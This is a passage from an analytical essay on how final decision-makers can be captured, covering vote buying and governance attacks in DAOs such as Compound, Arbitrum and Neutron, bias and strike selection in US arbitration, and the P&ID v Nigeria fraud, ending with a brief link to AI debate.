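At Compound, the votes came from people who owned their tokens. In July 2024, a large COMP holder known as Humpy and an allied group called the Golden Boys wanted the DAO to put part of its treasury into goldCOMP, an investment product the group had created. Tally's *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP* (2024) records that an early attempt failed, with about 118,500 votes in favor and 578,700 against. The quorum (the minimum needed to pass) was 400,000.

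Later that month they tried again with Proposal 289, which asked for 499,000 COMP for one year. It passed by 682,191 votes to 633,636 in a ballot that ran from Thursday night through the weekend. The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* reports that a security adviser to Compound had linked the campaign to several accounts that were amassing COMP on the open market.

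Support had grown almost sixfold, and opposition by less than a tenth. Only 57 addresses voted, according to Rekt News' *The Humpy Dance*. Another 49,000 votes against, or about $2.3 million worth of COMP, would have defeated the proposal.

The winners voted with COMP worth about $33 million, more than the $24 million their votes would have moved. But they still owned the tokens afterwards, so a 10 percent fall in the price would have cost them only $3.3 million. The price actually rose 5.6 percent when the two sides settled.

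The transfer could also have made the next vote easier to win. The 499,000 COMP exceeded the quorum, and Rekt News says the proposal gave the Golden Boys significant control over the tokens. If the group could vote with them, its side would have had nearly 1.2 million votes, almost twice as many as the opposition had cast.

Opponents responded with a proposal to let a committee cancel measures that had already passed. CoinDesk's *COMP Token Rises as Whale Backs Down on Supposed 'Governance Attack'* (2024) reports that before that proposal took effect, Humpy's side agreed to drop Proposal 289 in return for a new investment product under the DAO's control. It is debatable whether Proposal 289 was an attempted capture. Humpy's side broke no voting rule, and it argued that goldCOMP would earn a return for COMP holders. The best reason to call it capture is that the winners had voted to send the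 DAO's money to a fund they would largely control.

### Votes for rent

Renting votes is much cheaper than buying them. LobbyFi, a marketplace that operates in several DAOs, lets token holders delegate their votes to it and sells the use of the whole bloc, one proposal at a time. Its largest business has been in the DAO that governs Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum. Colebrander and Nave, in *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance*, found that 122 wallets had delegated Arbitrum's ARB tokens to LobbyFi, but one wallet supplied over 92 percent of the delegated tokens.

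In March 2025, Arbitrum's token holders elected three members of a committee to oversee OpCo, a new body that would carry out the DAO's strategy. LobbyFi's *OpCo* estimated that a seat was worth about 66 ether in pay and bonus. LobbyFi offered the votes for 5 ether, and a user called hitmonlee.eth accepted. According to CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO*, this was about $10,000 for the votes of 19.3 million ARB, worth over $6.5 million, so the rent was about 0.15 percent of the tokens' value. A candidate who wanted only the pay would profit on average if the votes raised their chance of winning by at least 8 percentage points.

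The votes went to Joseph Schiarizzi, who said he hadn't asked for them. He lost, finishing fourth with 26.3 million votes to the third-place candidate's 40.7 million, according to Goverland's *OpCo*. Without the rented votes, he would have had about 7 million and come sixth. Delegates pointed out in a forum thread, *DAO Discussion*, that the same purchase could have decided an election for five seats.

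The rent looks low even for the owner of the votes. The wallet that supplied most of them held about $6 million of ARB, so a bad decision that lowered the price by 1 percent would have cost its owner $60,000, six times the whole rent. Renting out votes makes sense only if the owner expects them to do little harm. LobbyFi encourages this belief by refusing to sell votes on proposals it considers dangerous, so its staff decide which of the DAO's proposals are open to bought votes.

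### How low turnout makes control cheap

A token holder who doesn't care about a vote has little reason to refuse money for it. *DAO Decentralization* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2023) models a voter who gains u if a proposal fails and loses u if it passes. She will support it for slightly more than 2u. If u is close to zero, so is the bribe, and it can be lower still if she doubts that her vote will matter.

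An attacker doesn't have to pay people who stay at home at all. Suppose that a share v of all tokens votes, and that one holder with a share w wants to defeat a proposal that the other voters support by two to one. The others' lead is a third of their votes, so the holder wins when

w > (v − w)/3, or w > v/4.

With full turnout, the holder needs just over 25 percent of all tokens. That falls to just over 12.5 percent when half of the tokens vote, which is the example Austgen and colleagues give, and to 2.5 percent at 10 percent turnout.

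A high quorum sets a minimum price for passing a proposal, but a DAO with few active voters may be unable to reach it. Abracadabra, a lending project, failed to pass a proposal to shut itself down, then succeeded in October 2026 after cutting its quorum from 3 billion tokens to 300 million. *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol* (Harrison, 2026) values the new quorum at about $26,000.

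Large DAOs are harder to capture. Colebrander and Nave estimate that an attacker would need about 200 million ARB to push a malicious proposal through Arbitrum's DAO, while only about 75 million were available to rent or borrow. But attackers bought control of several smaller DAOs in 2026. Antipov's *Скупили голоса — украли $20 миллионов* (2026) describes the theft of $20 million from BonkDAO, which manages a memecoin. Whale Alert's *Term Labs governance attack drains $8.5M after attacker buys control* (2026) covers the attack on a lending project, and White's *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* covers the attack on a blockchain that had gone into maintenance mode in June.

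| Target | Month in 2026 | Spent on votes | Result | Assets taken or exposed per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BonkDAO | July | About $4 million (outside estimate) | $20 million taken | $5 |
| Term Labs | August | $951 | $8.5 million taken | $8,900 |
| Neutron | September | $20,200 | $9.5 million exposed, $1.8 million taken | $470 |

Neutron's attacker bought tokens equal to less than a fifth of all those staked, so the attack probably succeeded because most other holders didn't vote. The vote also overrode the people in charge of two applications that ran on Neutron. They had protected their contracts with a multisig, an account that needs several people's signatures, but Antipov's *Купить власть за $20000 и украсть миллионы* (2026) explains that Neutron's token vote could override it. The attacker could therefore use the winning proposal to replace the contracts' administrators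 without breaking into anything.

The BonkDAO case is a test of the theory that a falling token price deters attackers. The price fell by about 7 percent after the news, a loss of about $280,000 on a $4 million holding, which is small compared with $20 million. The attackers may have more to fear from the police, since BonkDAO says it has identified the exchange wallets that bought the tokens.

### How a bribe can be private and enforceable

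Some vote buyers make their offers in public. After thieves took $80 million from a lending service run by Tribe DAO in April 2022, the DAO voted to repay the victims and then narrowly reversed itself. Two of the victims, Olympus DAO and Frax Finance, had together lost about $21 million. Colebrander and Nave recount that the two victims offered token holders about 10 cents a token, over $9 million in total, to support full repayment. That September, the DAO voted to repay everyone. The bribe arguably bought the right decision, but buyers who stood to gain as much from a bad decision could have bought it just as easily.

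An attacker with a worse cause would want to keep the deal secret. An ordinary smart contract, like those used to bribe Kleros's jurors, can enforce the deal, but anyone can read its terms.

Austgen and colleagues built a working prototype of a "Dark DAO", a scheme that enforces vote-buying deals and hides them. It uses trusted hardware, which can run a program without revealing its data even to the machine's owner. The program pays participants only if they vote as directed. It also keeps their participation confidential, so outsiders may see how people voted but can't tell who was paid. This secrecy removes the main safeguard in the LobbyFi case, where other delegates knew about the sale and could respond.

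The researchers considered Dark DAOs a future threat, because a few large holders decided most votes in 2023 and a briber could approach them directly. Their model implies that the risk of mass bribery rises as voting power spreads out, so designers who add voters to prevent capture could increase that risk.

Colebrander and Nave found no sign of a Dark DAO in Arbitrum. Across 69 proposals, no two wallets that voted regularly made identical choices every time. This is weak evidence, since a scheme that bought votes on a single proposal wouldn't make wallets vote identically on all the others.

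### Snapshots and delays

With a snapshot, a DAO counts the tokens each voter held at an earlier moment, usually before voting begins. This would have stopped the Beanstalk attack, because nobody can hold a flash loan from one transaction to the next. It would also have stopped Neutron's attacker, who bought the tokens about 11 minutes before the count. But the author of a malicious proposal knows when the vote is coming and can buy early, as BonkDAO's attackers did. Snapshots don't prevent renting either, because LobbyFi already has the votes when the snapshot is taken and can sell their use afterwards.

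The other common defence is a delay between passing a proposal and executing it, which gives people time to examine it, withdraw their money or negotiate. Beanstalk's 24-hour wait came before the vote. Anyone could read the proposal during that day, but the votes that would pass it didn't exist yet, and once they did, there was no time left to object.

A delay before a proposal takes effect is useful only if somebody is watching and has some way to stop the proposal. In August 2026, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance spotted a suspicious proposal aimed at a DAO's $1.2 million treasury. Faridi (2026), in *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat*, reports that less than 48 hours remained before the proposal could take effect. If stopping a proposal requires another token vote, the attacker may win that one too.

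### A veto creates a new final arbiter

Some DAOs therefore give a small group the power to block a vote. Arbitrum has a 12-member Security Council that can veto the DAO's proposals and make emergency changes to the software if nine members sign. To rob the treasury through a token vote, an attacker now has to win the vote and control four council members to prevent a veto. But the council is now the final arbiter and has far fewer people to corrupt, and an attacker who controls nine of them can use its emergency powers without a token vote.

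Token holders elect the council, so the votes that choose it are also for sale. In autumn 2025, the security firm blockful rented LobbyFi's votes for 1.4 ether and cast them for itself. It announced the purchase, called it a stress test and promised to resign if it won. Delegates who still had unused votes pushed it out of the six winning places. Blockful's *Governance Security* estimates that a guaranteed seat would take about 30 million ARB, worth $8.5 million.

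The delegates' success is only modest evidence that the election is safe, because a real attacker wouldn't have warned them. Entropy, a firm that works for the DAO, objected that blockful had risked Arbitrum's reputation to publicize a known weakness. Blockful replied that it had first raised the problem privately, without result.

After the attack on Neutron, the companies that run the neighboring Cosmos Hub network used a veto that didn't depend on any election. They halted the network for about 24 hours and moved at least 1.2 million of the attacker's coins to an account that a group of them controlled. This saved much of the money, but it also showed that the companies could do the same to an honest user.

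Arbitrum's council also used its powers in 2026, when it intervened in the effort to recover assets after an attack on another project, Kelp, according to Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key*. Token holders can still remove council members, and blockful warns that Binance, which holds over 800 million ARB, has enough to do this alone. But the council can veto token holders' decisions, so the outcome of a conflict may depend on who acts first. The council has a clear advantage there, because nine people can sign at once while thousands of token holders have to hold a vote.

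## Arbitration: choosing the judge instead of paying one

Someone who wants to control a DAO has to obtain votes. A party to an arbitration may not need to buy anything, because the parties help choose the arbitrator, a private judge whose ruling, called an award, binds both sides. A party that chooses arbitrators better than its opponent can win more than it deserves, even if it pays no bribes and every arbitrator is honest.

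Many Americans have agreed to arbitration without noticing, because the contract for a job, a phone plan or a brokerage account often requires disputes to go to an arbitrator instead of a court. Horton (2025) collected 582 such clauses from Fortune 500 companies. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025), in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, cite an estimate that mandatory arbitration covers 60 million American workers. They also report that the American Arbitration Association (AAA), the country's largest provider, oversaw 68,000 consumer cases in 2020, about five times the number of consumer protection lawsuits filed that year.

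### Why an award is final, and who picks the arbitrator

US courts can set aside an award for a few reasons, such as fraud or an arbitrator's evident partiality, but generally not because the arbitrator got the facts or the law wrong. In *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the parties can't add further grounds by contract. Supporters of arbitration say this finality keeps it quick and cheap. Courts elsewhere can intervene in extreme cases, as an English court did in 2023 when it found that a company had corrupted the evidence to win an award against Nigeria. But a court has no grounds to intervene when one side chose an honest arbitrator because it knew how she tends to rule.

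People who go to court usually can't choose their judge, although in places that elect judges they can spend money on a campaign. In arbitration, both sides have a say. Egan and colleagues describe how this works at FINRA, the body that regulates US brokers and runs arbitration between them and their customers:

1. FINRA randomly draws ten names from a roster of more than 7,000 arbitrators.
2. Each side can strike up to four names for any reason, and ranks the rest.
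3. The remaining arbitrator with the best combined ranking gets the case.

Claims above $100,000 generally go to three arbitrators, each chosen from a separate list. In 2017 FINRA lengthened some of the lists to 15 names and allowed six names to be struck. Arbitrators earn $300 for a hearing of up to four hours, so a typical four-day case pays between $1,200 and $2,900. They earn nothing for being on the roster, whereas a judge's salary doesn't depend on who likes her rulings.

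### The National Arbitration Forum

Sometimes one side chooses the institution that runs the arbitration. The National Arbitration Forum, a company in Minnesota, was the largest US provider of arbitration over consumer debts. Lenders named it in their contracts, and unless the parties agreed otherwise, the Forum picked the arbitrator. In July 2009 Minnesota's attorney general, Lori Swanson, sued it for consumer fraud, deceptive trade practices and false advertising.

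The Minnesota Attorney General's *Complaint* alleges that the Forum advertised its independence while hiding its ties to a debt collector. Accretive, a New York investment group, set up funds that paid $42 million for 40 percent of the company that ran the Forum's operations. Accretive also held 68.7 percent of Axiant, a collection agency that worked closely with the law firm Mann Bracken. In 2006, before these deals closed, Mann Bracken and a firm that later merged into it filed 58 percent of the Forum's 214,000 debt claims.

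In a November 2006 email quoted in the complaint, Michael Kelly, a Forum executive, wrote, "I cannot overstate our concern over the Mann Bracken relationship." He proposed that a new fund hold the investment so that no public information would connect it with Accretive.

Even without a shared owner, the Forum had reason to please lenders, because they decided whether to use it and consumers did not. It employed a vice president of "clause placement" and paid sales staff partly on commission for getting companies to name the Forum in their contracts. In one presentation, it told a financial company that customers didn't know what to expect from arbitration and were "more willing to pay".

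The Forum settled in less than a week and agreed to stop handling consumer cases, according to the Federalist Society's *National Arbitration Forum Settlement with Minnesota Attorney General* (2009). A news report, *State gets arbitrator to halt its work*, adds that the Forum admitted no wrongdoing and that Kelly blamed legal costs, the economy and uncertainty about future legislation. Because of the settlement, no court tested the allegations at trial.

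The fact that lenders won nearly all of these disputes is weaker evidence of capture than it seems. American Banker's *Minnesota Files Lawsuit Against Arbitration Company* quotes a defense of the industry that puts lenders' win rate in debt cases at 93.8 percent in arbitration and over 96 percent in court. Many debtors never respond to a claim, and the lender then usually wins wherever it files.

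The same fact makes capture hard to detect. Suppose lenders bring 1,000 claims and consumers contest 100 of them. If lenders win all the uncontested claims and half of the contested ones, they win 95 percent overall. If the arbitrators are so biased that lenders win 90 of the 100 contested claims, the overall rate rises only to 99 percent. A useful comparison between arbitration and court would cover only contested claims, and the defense doesn't include those figures.

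### Do repeat players win more often?

Employment disputes offer a better test, because someone who has lost a job and files a claim usually pursues it. Colvin's *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration* (2011) examined 3,945 cases that the AAA handled between 2003 and 2007 under procedures written by employers. Employees won something in 21.4 percent of the 1,213 cases that ended in an award. They did worse against employers that arbitrated repeatedly, and worse still when the arbitrator heard more than one case involving the same employer.

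| Employer and arbitrator | Awards | Employee won | Average award, counting losses as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer had only one case | 367 | 31.6% | $40,546 |
| Employer had several cases, but only one with this arbitrator | 628 | 18.6% | $19,146 |
| Employer had several cases with this arbitrator | 216 | 12.0% | $7,451 |

Controlling for the year and for whether the employee had a lawyer hardly changed the gaps in win rates. The employer paid all of the arbitration fees except a small filing fee in 97 percent of cases. AAA policy requires this so that employees can afford to bring a claim, but it means that only one side pays the arbitrator.

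The first two rows could differ even if the arbitrators were honest. A large employer can afford better lawyers, may treat its staff more fairly, and may settle strong claims before they reach an arbitrator. Suppose two employers each face 100 claims, 30 of them valid, and an arbitrator decides every case correctly. One employer settles nothing, so its employees win 30 percent of their cases. The other settles 18 of the valid claims, so its employees win only 12 of the remaining 82, or about 15 percent. The arbitrator would seem to favor the second employer.

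The third row is harder to explain this way, because it compares repeat players with one another. Colvin suggests that arbitrators may favor an employer in the hope of more work, or that employers learn which arbitrators tend to rule for them. But an employer with 50 cases is much more likely to meet the same arbitrator twice than an employer with two, so the third row probably contains larger companies than the second. Colvin's statistical controls don't account for this, because they group together all employers with more than one case.

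Employers may also rehire an arbitrator after a win and drop her after a loss. The first case of each repeated pairing would then tend to be a win for the employer, even if the arbitrator never changed how she ruled. Colvin checked this by counting only the second and later cases of each pairing as repeats. Employees still won only 11 or 12 percent of those, compared with 17 or 18 percent of other cases against repeat players. But there were only 123 repeats, and the evidence for a difference was weaker.

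David Horton and Andrea Cann Chandrasekher studied much larger samples and grouped companies by how often they went to arbitration. They covered 4,839 consumer cases in *After the Revolution* (2015), 5,883 employment disputes in *Employment Arbitration After the Revolution* (2016) and 40,680 cases from four providers in *Arbitration Nation* (2019). In several kinds of dispute, people did worse against the companies that arbitrated most, but no worse against occasional repeat players than against companies with a single case. In a draft, *Empirically Investigating the Source of the Repeat Player Effect in Consumer Arbitration* (2019), they used 4,570 consumer awards to test whether companies improve with practice. They found that the advantage probably comes much more from characteristics of the companies themselves than from their experience of arbitration.

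This supports the view that big companies win because they have money and good lawyers. But it doesn't rule out that they also gain from the selection process, since even a company in its first case can learn a lot about arbitrators by hiring a law firm that has kept records on them.

Big companies may have the same advantage in court. The legal scholar Marc Galanter was writing about courts when he described the repeat player in 1974. *Privatized Justice* (Wintman, 2021), an undergraduate thesis on AAA employment cases from 2012 to 2018, found that the largest employers had a significant advantage, but it found no evidence that this advantage was unique to arbitration.

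Direct comparisons between arbitration and courts conflict. Colvin cites research in which employees won 36.4 percent of federal discrimination trials, compared with his figure of 21.4 percent for arbitration. The arbitration firm FedArb, in *Fairer, Faster, Better*, promotes a Chamber of Commerce study in which employees won more than 32 percent of arbitrations decided between 2014 and 2018 but only 11 percent of decided lawsuits. The figures may not count the same things. Judges dismiss many weak claims before trial, so employees' success rate in court looks much lower if those claims count as losses. Neither comparison shows how the same case would fare in court and in arbitration.

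### How striking names can shift the outcome

Suppose faulty code costs the client in the coding example $100,000, and the client asks an arbitrator to make the developer pay. The ten arbitrators on the list are honest but disagree about how much responsibility a developer should bear. Their awards would be $5,000, $15,000, $25,000 and so on up to $95,000. Each side strikes four names, and one of the remaining arbitrators is chosen at random.

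| Who knows the arbitrators' records | Arbitrators who might get the case | Average award |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | Any of the ten | $50,000 |
| Both sides | The two who would award $45,000 or $55,000 | $50,000 |
| Only the developer | The six who would award $55,000 or less | $30,000 |

If both sides know the arbitrators' records, they strike each other's favorites and leave the moderate ones. If only the developer knows them, it strikes the four most generous arbitrators, while the client strikes names without that information. The client loses $20,000 on average, even though every arbitrator awards what she thinks is right. An investigator who checked each arbitrator for bribes or changes in behavior would find neither.

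Giving both sides more strikes makes this worse for the client. With one strike each, the average award is $45,000, and each further strike, up to four, lowers it by $5,000. A list of 15 names with six strikes each gives the same $30,000 average as a list of ten with four, if the arbitrators' views are spread evenly over the same range.

Records would be even easier to collect if the candidates were AI models. The developer could test each model on its old code before any dispute arose and note which ones were lenient. The client might have no comparable code to use.

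### Evidence from securities cases

Brokerage firms are said to keep private lists of arbitrators to strike. To test whether firms choose arbitrators better than their customers do, Egan and colleagues studied 4,699 disputes between customers and financial advisers from 1998 to 2019. They estimated how generous each arbitrator was compared with others in the same place and year, adjusting for the type of claim, the financial product and the adviser's record.

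An arbitrator who was one standard deviation more industry-friendly awarded 14 percentage points less of the amount claimed, or $33,600 less on the median claim of $240,000. Adding the arbitrator's identity to the analysis raised the share of variation in awards explained from 19 to 55 percent. About half of that increase may be noise, because the share still reached 37 percent when the researchers shuffled the arbitrators at random.

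For 536 cases, the researchers had the lists that FINRA sent to both sides. Arbitrators who gave below-average awards were roughly 50 percent more likely to be selected than those who gave above-average ones. If both sides had been equally good at striking names, neither group should have had an advantage. FINRA draws the lists at random and the researchers compared arbitrators on the same list, so differences between cases can't easily explain the result.

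Two other findings suggest that knowledge is the reason. Customers who hired lawyers specializing in these disputes got arbitrators whose awards were about 8 percentage points higher than those of the arbitrators self-represented customers got. And when FINRA replaced unlimited strikes with a limit of four in 2007, the firms' advantage fell by more than half.

Customers could in principle learn what the firms know. FINRA sends them a report on each candidate that lists her earlier cases, but a customer would have to find the awards in those cases and work out whether they were unusually low. A firm can spread the cost of this research over hundreds of disputes, while most customers will only have one.

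### When arbitrators compete for work

Honest arbitrators may not stay honest if firms keep striking the generous ones. In the coding example, the arbitrator who would award $65,000 never gets a case when only the developer knows the records. To get work, she has to become less generous than some of her colleagues, who then have a reason to lower their own awards. If arbitrators cared only about money, they would all end up as favorable to the developer as possible.

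Egan and colleagues built a model of this competition. Let b be the share of a claim that an arbitrator thinks is fair, a the share she would actually award, and S(a) her chance of being selected. Her expected payoff is

S(a) × (fee − θ|a − b|),

where θ measures how much she dislikes departing from what she thinks is fair. Lowering her award raises her chance of selection, but makes each case less satisfying to decide. To fit the roughly 5-point rise in awards after the 2007 reform, the researchers set θ at $10,000, which means that an arbitrator would lower an award by one percentage point for an extra $100.

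Under the current system, customers receive an average of 53 percent of what they claim. The model predicts they would receive 61 percent if FINRA assigned arbitrators at random. With an average claim of about $750,000, the difference is worth $60,000 a case. About 60 percent of it comes from firms striking customer-friendly arbitrators from the list, and the other 40 percent from arbitrators favoring the industry to get work. A customer who hires an expert lawyer can avoid the first loss but not the second, because arbitrators have already adapted to a system in which most customers know little about them.

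Reforms meant to help customers can therefore hurt them. In the model, doubling arbitrators' pay lowers the average award by 6 percentage points, because arbitrators compete harder for each case. Raising the number of strikes from four to six on a ten-name list also lowers it by 6 points. If customers knew as much as firms, either change would instead push arbitrators toward the middle. Lengthening the list to 15 names without adding strikes raises the average award by 3.7 points, because a firm can then remove a smaller share of the generous arbitrators.

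The evidence that firms are better at striking names is much stronger than the estimate of how far arbitrators lean. The data show how arbitrators compare with one another, but estimating how they would have ruled without the need to compete requires the model. The model assumes that customers know nothing about individual arbitrators, and it measures fairness by the arbitrators' own beliefs, which could be too generous or too harsh.

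### Loyalty to the side that appointed you

International arbitration often uses a panel of three, with each side appointing one member. An appointee might favor the side that chose her because it picked someone who already agreed with it (a selection effect), or because being chosen makes her more sympathetic to it (an affiliation effect). These effects are hard to separate using past rulings, so Puig and Strezhnev (2017), in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, ran an experiment with professional arbitrators.

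Wolters Kluwer's *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators* describes an experiment in which 266 participants read about an imaginary dispute and decided how the two sides should divide the costs of the arbitration. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to be told which party had appointed them and others to a blind appointment, which hid who had chosen them. Those who knew which party had appointed them were about 20 percentage points more likely to make the other side bear the costs. No real party had picked them for their views or could offer them future work, so neither selection nor money explains the difference.

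The participants decided only who should pay the costs. Arbitrators have wide discretion over costs, and the effect may be smaller on questions with clearer answers. The experiment also tested individuals instead of panels. If the two appointees on a panel are equally biased toward the sides that chose them, their biases may cancel out and leave the third member to decide. A party would then gain more from influencing who the third member is than from finding a more loyal appointee.

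Puig and Strezhnev's result suggests that hiding who appointed each arbitrator would reduce the affiliation effect. It would not prevent selection, because each side could still appoint someone whose published views or past rulings favored its case. An arbitrator might also guess who had appointed her as soon as she heard which side's arguments matched her views.

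## Process and Industrial Developments v Nigeria: honest arbitrators, corrupted evidence

A party that can corrupt the evidence doesn't need to influence the arbitrators. Process and Industrial Developments (P&ID), a company registered in the British Virgin Islands, won an award of $6.6 billion against Nigeria in January 2017 over a gas contract that neither side had performed. By October 2023, interest had raised the debt to more than $11 billion. That month the English High Court found that P&ID had obtained the award by fraud. In his judgment, *The Federal Republic of Nigeria v Process & Industrial Developments Ltd*, Knowles (2023) described the three arbitrators as "of the greatest experience and standing" and did not find that any of them was corrupt.

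### How an unbuilt plant came to be worth $6.6 billion

Under the 20-page contract, signed in January 2010, Nigeria would deliver free gas for 20 years to a plant that P&ID would build in the city of Calabar. P&ID would extract propane, butane and other liquids to sell, and return the rest, about 85 percent, for use in power stations. Nigeria never delivered any gas, and P&ID never built the plant or paid the fee of about $140,000 for the land.

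P&ID began arbitration in August 2012. Each side nominated one arbitrator, and Lord Hoffmann, a retired judge of Britain's highest court, chaired the panel. Nigeria argued that it couldn't deliver gas to a plant that didn't exist. The arbitrators rejected this in 2015 because the contract also required Nigeria to arrange pipelines and supplies, which it hadn't done. They thought it would have been "commercially absurd" for P&ID to build a plant in the meantime.

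The damages were the profits P&ID would have made over 20 years, so they depended on whether it would have built the plant. The majority wrote that if P&ID couldn't have built it, the company would be entitled only to nominal damages. They found it highly likely that P&ID would have gone ahead. Nigeria's nominee, Bayo Ojo, dissented from the final award.

Nigeria's arguments on interest rates then worked against it. It asked the arbitrators to discount future profits by 7 percent a year to reflect the risk of investing in Nigeria. If the profits were the same every year, this would have cut the award to about $4.5 billion. The majority discounted them by only 2.65 percent, but accepted Nigeria's reasons for 7 percent when it set the interest on the unpaid award. That interest added about $460 million a year to the debt.

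### What P&ID hid from the arbitrators

P&ID had bribed Grace Taiga, the legal director of Nigeria's petroleum ministry, who handled some of the contract's drafting and advised the minister to sign it. It paid her daughter $5,000 about two weeks before the signing and £5,000 in March 2010. A company schedule labelled the second payment "Gas Contract". Taiga said $5,000 was a year's salary before allowances. Her memo to the minister listed P&ID's concessions but didn't warn him that Nigeria could owe billions for failing to supply gas, even if P&ID had built nothing.

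The arbitrators therefore treated a lopsided contract as a bargain that Nigeria had freely made. Knowles wrote that the whole case would have looked different to them if they had known about the bribes. He found that P&ID kept paying Taiga during the arbitration to keep her quiet. The bribes may not explain all the contract's terms, since several other companies obtained similar promises of free gas under the same government program.

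P&ID also gave the arbitrators false evidence. Its only factual witness, its chairman Michael Quinn, claimed in a written statement that P&ID had all the finance in place and had completed 90 percent of the engineering designs. Knowles found that Quinn knew both claims were false. Engineers had done about $40 million of work, but for an earlier project that a Nigerian businessman had paid for. P&ID wrote in a draft memo from 2009 that none of this work would be used at Calabar. The lie was harder to spot because the contractors and their drawings were real.

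Quinn also said in his statement that he would explain how the contract "came about", but he left out the bribes. He died before the hearing on liability, so nobody could cross-examine him. The majority relied on his statement when it found that P&ID would have built the plant, and the billions in damages for breach of contract depended on that finding.

P&ID was also reading Nigeria's confidential legal documents. It received the first within a month of the start of the arbitration, and many more followed. In November 2014, P&ID offered to settle for $1.5 billion and obtained the report in which Nigeria's legal team recommended settling for $1.1 billion. The following May, Nigeria's counsel were instructed by letter to propose $400 million. P&ID received the letter the day it was written, and rejected the offer.

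The arbitrators never saw these documents, but the leak helped protect the false evidence because it let P&ID monitor whether Nigeria had discovered the deception. In February 2016, for example, P&ID received a letter in which Nigeria's English solicitors recommended investigating P&ID's finances and track record. The arbitrators thought each side could prepare its case in private.

Knowles couldn't establish who had leaked the documents. He found that two of P&ID's lawyers knew they weren't entitled to see them and kept quiet because of the money they hoped to make. If P&ID won, one stood to receive up to £3 billion and the other up to £850 million.

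### A defence that tested almost nothing

Nigeria could have challenged Quinn's claims, but its ministries and state oil company spent much of the case arguing over who should pay the lawyers. Nigeria missed deadlines and filed no evidence for the jurisdiction hearing. Before the liability hearing, the arbitrators ordered it to list the facts it disputed in Quinn's statement. It listed six, none about finance or engineering, so the arbitrators treated his claims on those subjects as uncontested. The liability hearing lasted half a day, and Nigeria's lead counsel had flown in that morning.

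Nigeria prepared even less well for the hearing on damages. It appointed new lead counsel less than seven weeks beforehand. Its experts' reports were nine and 26 pages long, while those of P&ID's experts were 85 and 35. The arbitrators noted that Nigeria's experts didn't seem to have seen Quinn's statement. Counsel left many of P&ID's estimates unchallenged. When Lord Hoffmann asked for any authority that a company must have spent money on a contract before it can claim lost profits, counsel cited a case that didn't answer the question. Knowles concluded that counsel hadn't understood what the arbitrators were asking.

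Nigeria later alleged that P&ID had corrupted its own first lead counsel, Olasupo Shasore. Knowles found this unproven. Shasore had repeatedly urged the government to gather evidence and hire experts, and had argued forcefully at the liability hearing. Nigeria had also hired him again for another large arbitration. He had given $100,000 each to two of the officials handling the defence, but the evidence didn't show that the money was a bribe from P&ID. On these findings, P&ID didn't need to corrupt Shasore, because the government kept him short of instructions, documents and evidence.

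### What the arbitrators could have asked

Knowles blamed Nigeria for most of these failures, but he didn't think the arbitrators had done all they could to question its lawyers. Several things puzzled him:

- Why was a contract worth billions so short, and why had Nigeria agreed to such terms?
- If it was absurd for P&ID to build a plant without gas, was it also absurd for Nigeria to lay pipelines to a plant that didn't exist?
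- Why was Nigeria struggling to meet deadlines and produce evidence when so much public money was at stake?

P&ID's estimate of its losses had also tripled from $1.992 billion since the arbitration began. The arbitrators couldn't know that P&ID had offered to settle for $850 million in April 2015, about an eighth of what they later awarded.

Knowles accepted that arbitrators may rely on the parties' lawyers to raise their clients' points, and that views differ on how much further arbitrators should go. His questions might not have exposed the fraud, since Nigeria's lawyers apparently didn't know about the bribes. Demanding P&ID's records would have been a stronger test. The rules allowed the arbitrators to require documents at any time, and P&ID would have struggled to produce agreements for finance it didn't have.

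Replacing the arbitrators, paying them more or appointing ten instead of three would not have helped unless the panel had demanded better evidence. Ojo's dissent suggests that different arbitrators might have awarded less, but he knew no more about the bribes than his colleagues.

### Reopening a final award

English law allows a court to set aside an award for a "serious irregularity" that causes substantial injustice, as Fenwick Elliott's *The English High Court sets aside multibillion-dollar arbitral award* explains. Fraud counts, but an ordinary mistake about the contract does not. Knowles found part of the arbitrators' reasoning hard to follow, but he said repeatedly that it wasn't his job to decide whether they had been right. Nigeria had already tried to challenge their reasoning in December 2015, and the court refused to hear the challenge because it was late and had no merit.

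The time limit for a challenge is 28 days. Nigeria first fought enforcement on other grounds and didn't allege fraud in the English court until December 2019, almost three years after the final award. In 2020 another judge extended the deadline because he saw a strong initial case that P&ID had obtained the awards by fraud.

Nigeria also had to deal with the rule that a party that took part in an arbitration generally can't object later on grounds it could have discovered at the time with reasonable diligence. Lloyd's Law Reporter's *Federal Republic of Nigeria v Process & Industrial Developments Ltd* lists this rule among the issues in the case. A careless defence can therefore let a fraud succeed and then make it harder to undo.

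The challenge was expensive as well as late. The trial took eight weeks, and interest added about $1.8 billion to the debt between Nigeria's application and the judgment. P&ID could afford a long fight because an investor had agreed to provide $22.5 million to enforce the award.

Nigeria's case depended on records that the arbitrators never had. In May 2020, a US court ordered disclosure of records from ten banks, and those records showed payments to Taiga's daughter. Courts in the Cayman Islands, Cyprus and the British Virgin Islands later ordered disclosure of other documents, and an English judge ordered P&ID and others to hand over text messages.

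Nigeria learned of the leak only in October 2021, when a law firm then acting for P&ID found the documents and reported them. Knowles acknowledged that Nigeria would have struggled to prove parts of its case without documents that P&ID itself had disclosed. He concluded that P&ID had won "only by practising the most severe abuses of the arbitral process", according to New Law Journal.

### When an honest last judge fails

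P&ID's false evidence succeeded because P&ID controlled most of the record, Nigeria didn't test it and the arbitrators didn't investigate it themselves. Let a be the chance that the opponent exposes a false claim, and j the chance that the judge does so if the opponent fails. The claim survives with probability

(1 − a)(1 − j).

Suppose the developer in the coding example files fake test results, and the three engineers never run their own tests, so j is zero. The fake has a 20 percent chance of surviving if a well-prepared client exposes it 80 percent of the time, and a 90 percent chance if a disorganized client exposes it 10 percent of the time. Adding seven more engineers who also run no tests doesn't change these chances. But if the original three ran their own tests in half of all cases, and those tests always revealed the truth, the fake's chance of surviving with the disorganized client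 would fall from 90 to 45 percent.

If the client's plans leak, *a* falls, because the developer can learn which results the client intends to check and prepare an explanation. AI debate also depends on *a*, because it needs a capable and honest opponent to point out the lie.

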